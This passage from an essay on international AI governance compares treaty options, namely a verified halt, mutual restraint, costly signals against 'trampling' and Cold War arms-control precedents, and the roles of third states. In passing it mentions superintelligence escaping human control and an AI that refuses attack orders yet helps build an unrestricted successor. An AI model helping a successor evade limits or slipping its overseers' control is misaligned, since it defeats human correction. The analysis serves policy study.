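| Mutual restraint and resilience | For the mutual promises | No | Only through safety work |
| AGI Rideout | No | No | Not directly |

Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty for a verified halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would let countries keep making and using AI chips, but would require monitoring of large groups of chips to prevent dangerous development. The technology for checking what chips are doing is immature, so the researchers expect that inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch the chips off. Sensitive sites would get less invasive checks, which makes the treaty easier to accept but might seem unfair and would give cheats an obvious place to hide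 banned work.

The strongest objection to a halt is that better algorithms could let a small, hidden group of chips do what now takes a huge data centre. The drafters propose starting early, because monitoring becomes harder as AI advances and might become impossible, but many leaders still doubt that they need a halt. Destroying chips would also lengthen the "breakout time", the time between starting to cheat and succeeding, unless algorithms improved. The draft keeps the chips so that people can benefit from them.

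An agreement that limits how a superintelligence is used, like the second clause of Belfield's proposal, would let the project continue. But peaceful research can also lead to weapons, and a dominant winner could break its promises. Supporters can reply that the limits could be built into the system, but the technology to do that doesn't yet exist.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its infrastructure and society against AI-related threats. He considers this strengthening the most important part, because he wants each side to be able to survive an attack and retaliate, as the nuclear powers could in the Cold War.

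This plan depends on progress being gradual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would do little to reassure the side that was behind. He replies that resilience would also help countries absorb shocks in a crisis. That would help against sabotage, terrorism or a limited accident, but perhaps not against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Investing to keep up could also look to rivals like racing to get ahead.

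Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which relies on a resilient AI industry and counters to AI-enabled weapons, requires no promises from China. But China might see these preparations as a way to protect an American bid for dominance. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues partly answers this objection by arguing that most measures that protect data centres add little to a country's ability to attack, whereas striking an adversary's weapons in advance could frighten it into war. He also admits that a state can't both maximise its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

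Rideout is the easiest of the four for one government to begin, but it leaves both sides free to race. Only the halt directly addresses the danger that the winner loses control, but it requires the most trust, inspection and political effort.

### Promising not to threaten a rival's survival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a narrower promise, in which the United States would develop powerful AI but commit never to use it for "trampling", their term for threatening another country's survival. It could still grow richer and out-innovate its rivals. The aim would be to give China and others less reason to start a preventive war.

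China would have two reasons for doubt. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that superintelligence had made vastly richer and stronger. And even if today's American leaders were sincere, their successors might not be, or power might change the leaders themselves. To be believed, the United States would have to give some costly signal of its intentions. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

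| Cost | Example | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the promise is broken | A public pledge that puts the country's reputation at risk | A dominant country may not need its reputation |
| Paid now, whatever happens | Research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Paid later, whatever happens | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive government would pay it too |
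| Paid now and recovered by keeping the promise | AI chips held in another country | Dominance may be worth more than the chips |

Signals usually work because only a sincere government will accept the losses they involve. Here, an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war, since it hopes to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore accept any fixed loss that a peaceful government would. Only a loss that depends on whether it keeps its promise gives it a reason to behave differently.

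The most promising example is AI chips, many of which the United States could keep in a country it doesn't control and use remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But if domination were worth 100 to an aggressive administration and the chips were worth 30, the prospect of losing them would not deter it. A superintelligence might also help the administration recover the chips, although that would require striking the host and the rival at the same time.

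A stronger approach is to make it impossible for the United States to trample on China. American AI systems could be built without the necessary abilities, or built to refuse to use them even if the government asked. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and China would have to be sure that no secret system lacked these limits. A system that refused to attack might still help build a successor that didn't refuse. Locking its values in place could prevent that, but would make the system harder to correct if those values were wrong.

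In the meantime, the United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI systems should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike and could demand more information about secret weapons programmes. Any of these steps might backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons were close. Patell and Guest think that no single step would be enough, but several together might be.

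Their case is strongest when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China. China's overall risk of being trampled is 15%. In the earlier example of preventive attack, sabotage with little downside was worthwhile when this risk was above 12.5%. If restraint measures halved the chance that the United States would trample China after gaining the advantage, the overall risk would fall to 7.5% and China would do better to wait.

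The promise fails if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. It also offers nothing to a government that mainly fears a loss of control.

### Two arms-control treaties

Two Cold War treaties handled inspection differently. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, because each superpower might otherwise build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missiles.

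| | ABM Treaty, 1972 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Soviet Union | United States and Soviet Union |
| Limit | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km |
| Verification | Satellites and other outside observation | The same, plus inspectors at bases and outside one factory in each country |
| Military value of what they gave up | Uncertain, since the defences were unreliable | Considerable, but other missiles could hit many of the same targets |
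| End | The United States withdrew in 2002 | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

The ABM Treaty needed no inspectors because missile defences required enormous radars that took years to build. The two sides could also have different motives for agreeing. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. A Chinese or American government could likewise accept limits on AI because those limits would hurt its rival more.

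The INF Treaty made inspection easier by banning the missiles completely. Any missile found after the deadline was a violation, so inspectors did not have to check a count against a permitted number. At the two factories, they checked what left the gates without touring the production lines. A complete ban on certain training runs might likewise be easier to inspect than a limit on their size. Watching the gates of a data centre would achieve much less, because someone could send a finished model out over a cable.

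The ABM and INF treaties both lasted for decades, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty with helping to stabilise competition between East and West. But countries outside the treaties weakened both. The United States left the ABM Treaty partly because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and American officials complained that the INF Treaty did not limit China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same pressure if a third country began to catch up.

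Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront cheats because it wants to protect the negotiations. It says the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The ABM Treaty gives this some support. The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar by satellite in 1983 but stayed in the treaty. However, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, so waiting did not lead to disaster. A government might not have six years to wait if its rival were secretly building a superintelligence.

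### Is cooperation in each side's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the likely winner of a race should want to avoid it. Racing raises several separate risks, including loss of control, misuse, preventive war and the gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Making AI obedient would remove only some of these. Solving the others takes laws, diplomacy and institutional changes, which governments can't speed up as easily as research.

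Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaced it. Winning the race might also be less valuable than it looks. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, which would be difficult if they could steal its models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps:

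| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the extra risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a trust game, in which a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Before that step, it should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. So most of the case depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but this step changes the order too. The higher value is reasonable if cooperation brings effective verification and joint safety research, but sceptics dispute whether rivals can achieve these.

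The best argument against cooperation is that, even though a race is dangerous, a leading country gives up a real advantage by stopping, while a rival that cheats may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that penalties would have to be very strong and that few concrete proposals exist. Sanctions might not deter a country that expects to dominate the world economy soon.

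A pause might also delay medical and economic benefits. It could delay safety research too, because researchers learn from studying advanced systems and may need them to help control later ones. Some American leaders would argue that a long pause helps China more, because it gives China time to catch up.

These arguments are strong against an unverified promise to stop, but weaker against a conditional agreement that either side can leave once it detects cheating, provided it still has time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore make a convincing case for trying to cooperate, but not for assuming that an agreement would last. Governments could begin with limits that are easy to check and would leave them little worse off if they failed. The incident channel that the United States and China set up in 2026 requires even less of them.

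A change of government can help or hurt an agreement between rivals. Patell and Guest fear that a new leader would abandon an old promise. But according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, the uncertainty created by leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible. A rival unsure what the next government will want may prefer to agree on some limits now.

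### What third states could do

Countries outside the race could make inspections less dangerous. Inspectors sent by a neutral country could report only whether a data centre was following the rules, so each rival would learn less about how to attack the other. Both rivals would have to trust the inspectors to keep their secrets, and Iraq did not trust its inspectors to do that. A third country could also host the chips that Patell and Guest want the United States to put at risk, if it were willing to become a target.

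Some countries have more direct influence because they supply the industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories depend on. They could agree to supply only countries that accept inspections. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar arrangement among nuclear exporters, which shut India out of sensitive trade until 2008. They doubt that export controls can work as well for AI, since Chinese developers have kept advancing despite American restrictions.

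Companies might support such rules to protect their sales, as they might with the AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Trade penalties could also make mutual restraint stable without a threat of war. In the game at the start of this section, this would happen if other countries could lower a lone racer's payoff by more than 1. If they could lower every racer's payoff by more than 2, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The penalties would have to begin early, while the racer still needed foreign markets and suppliers.

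Third states can undermine an agreement too. One might rent computing power to companies escaping the rules, or start its own project while the United States and China held back. The two governments could offer such countries a share of the benefits in return for joining, and threaten to cut off their supply of chips if they refused. They would have to keep that offer believable, because a country that expected them to dominate it anyway would have little reason to give up its own project.
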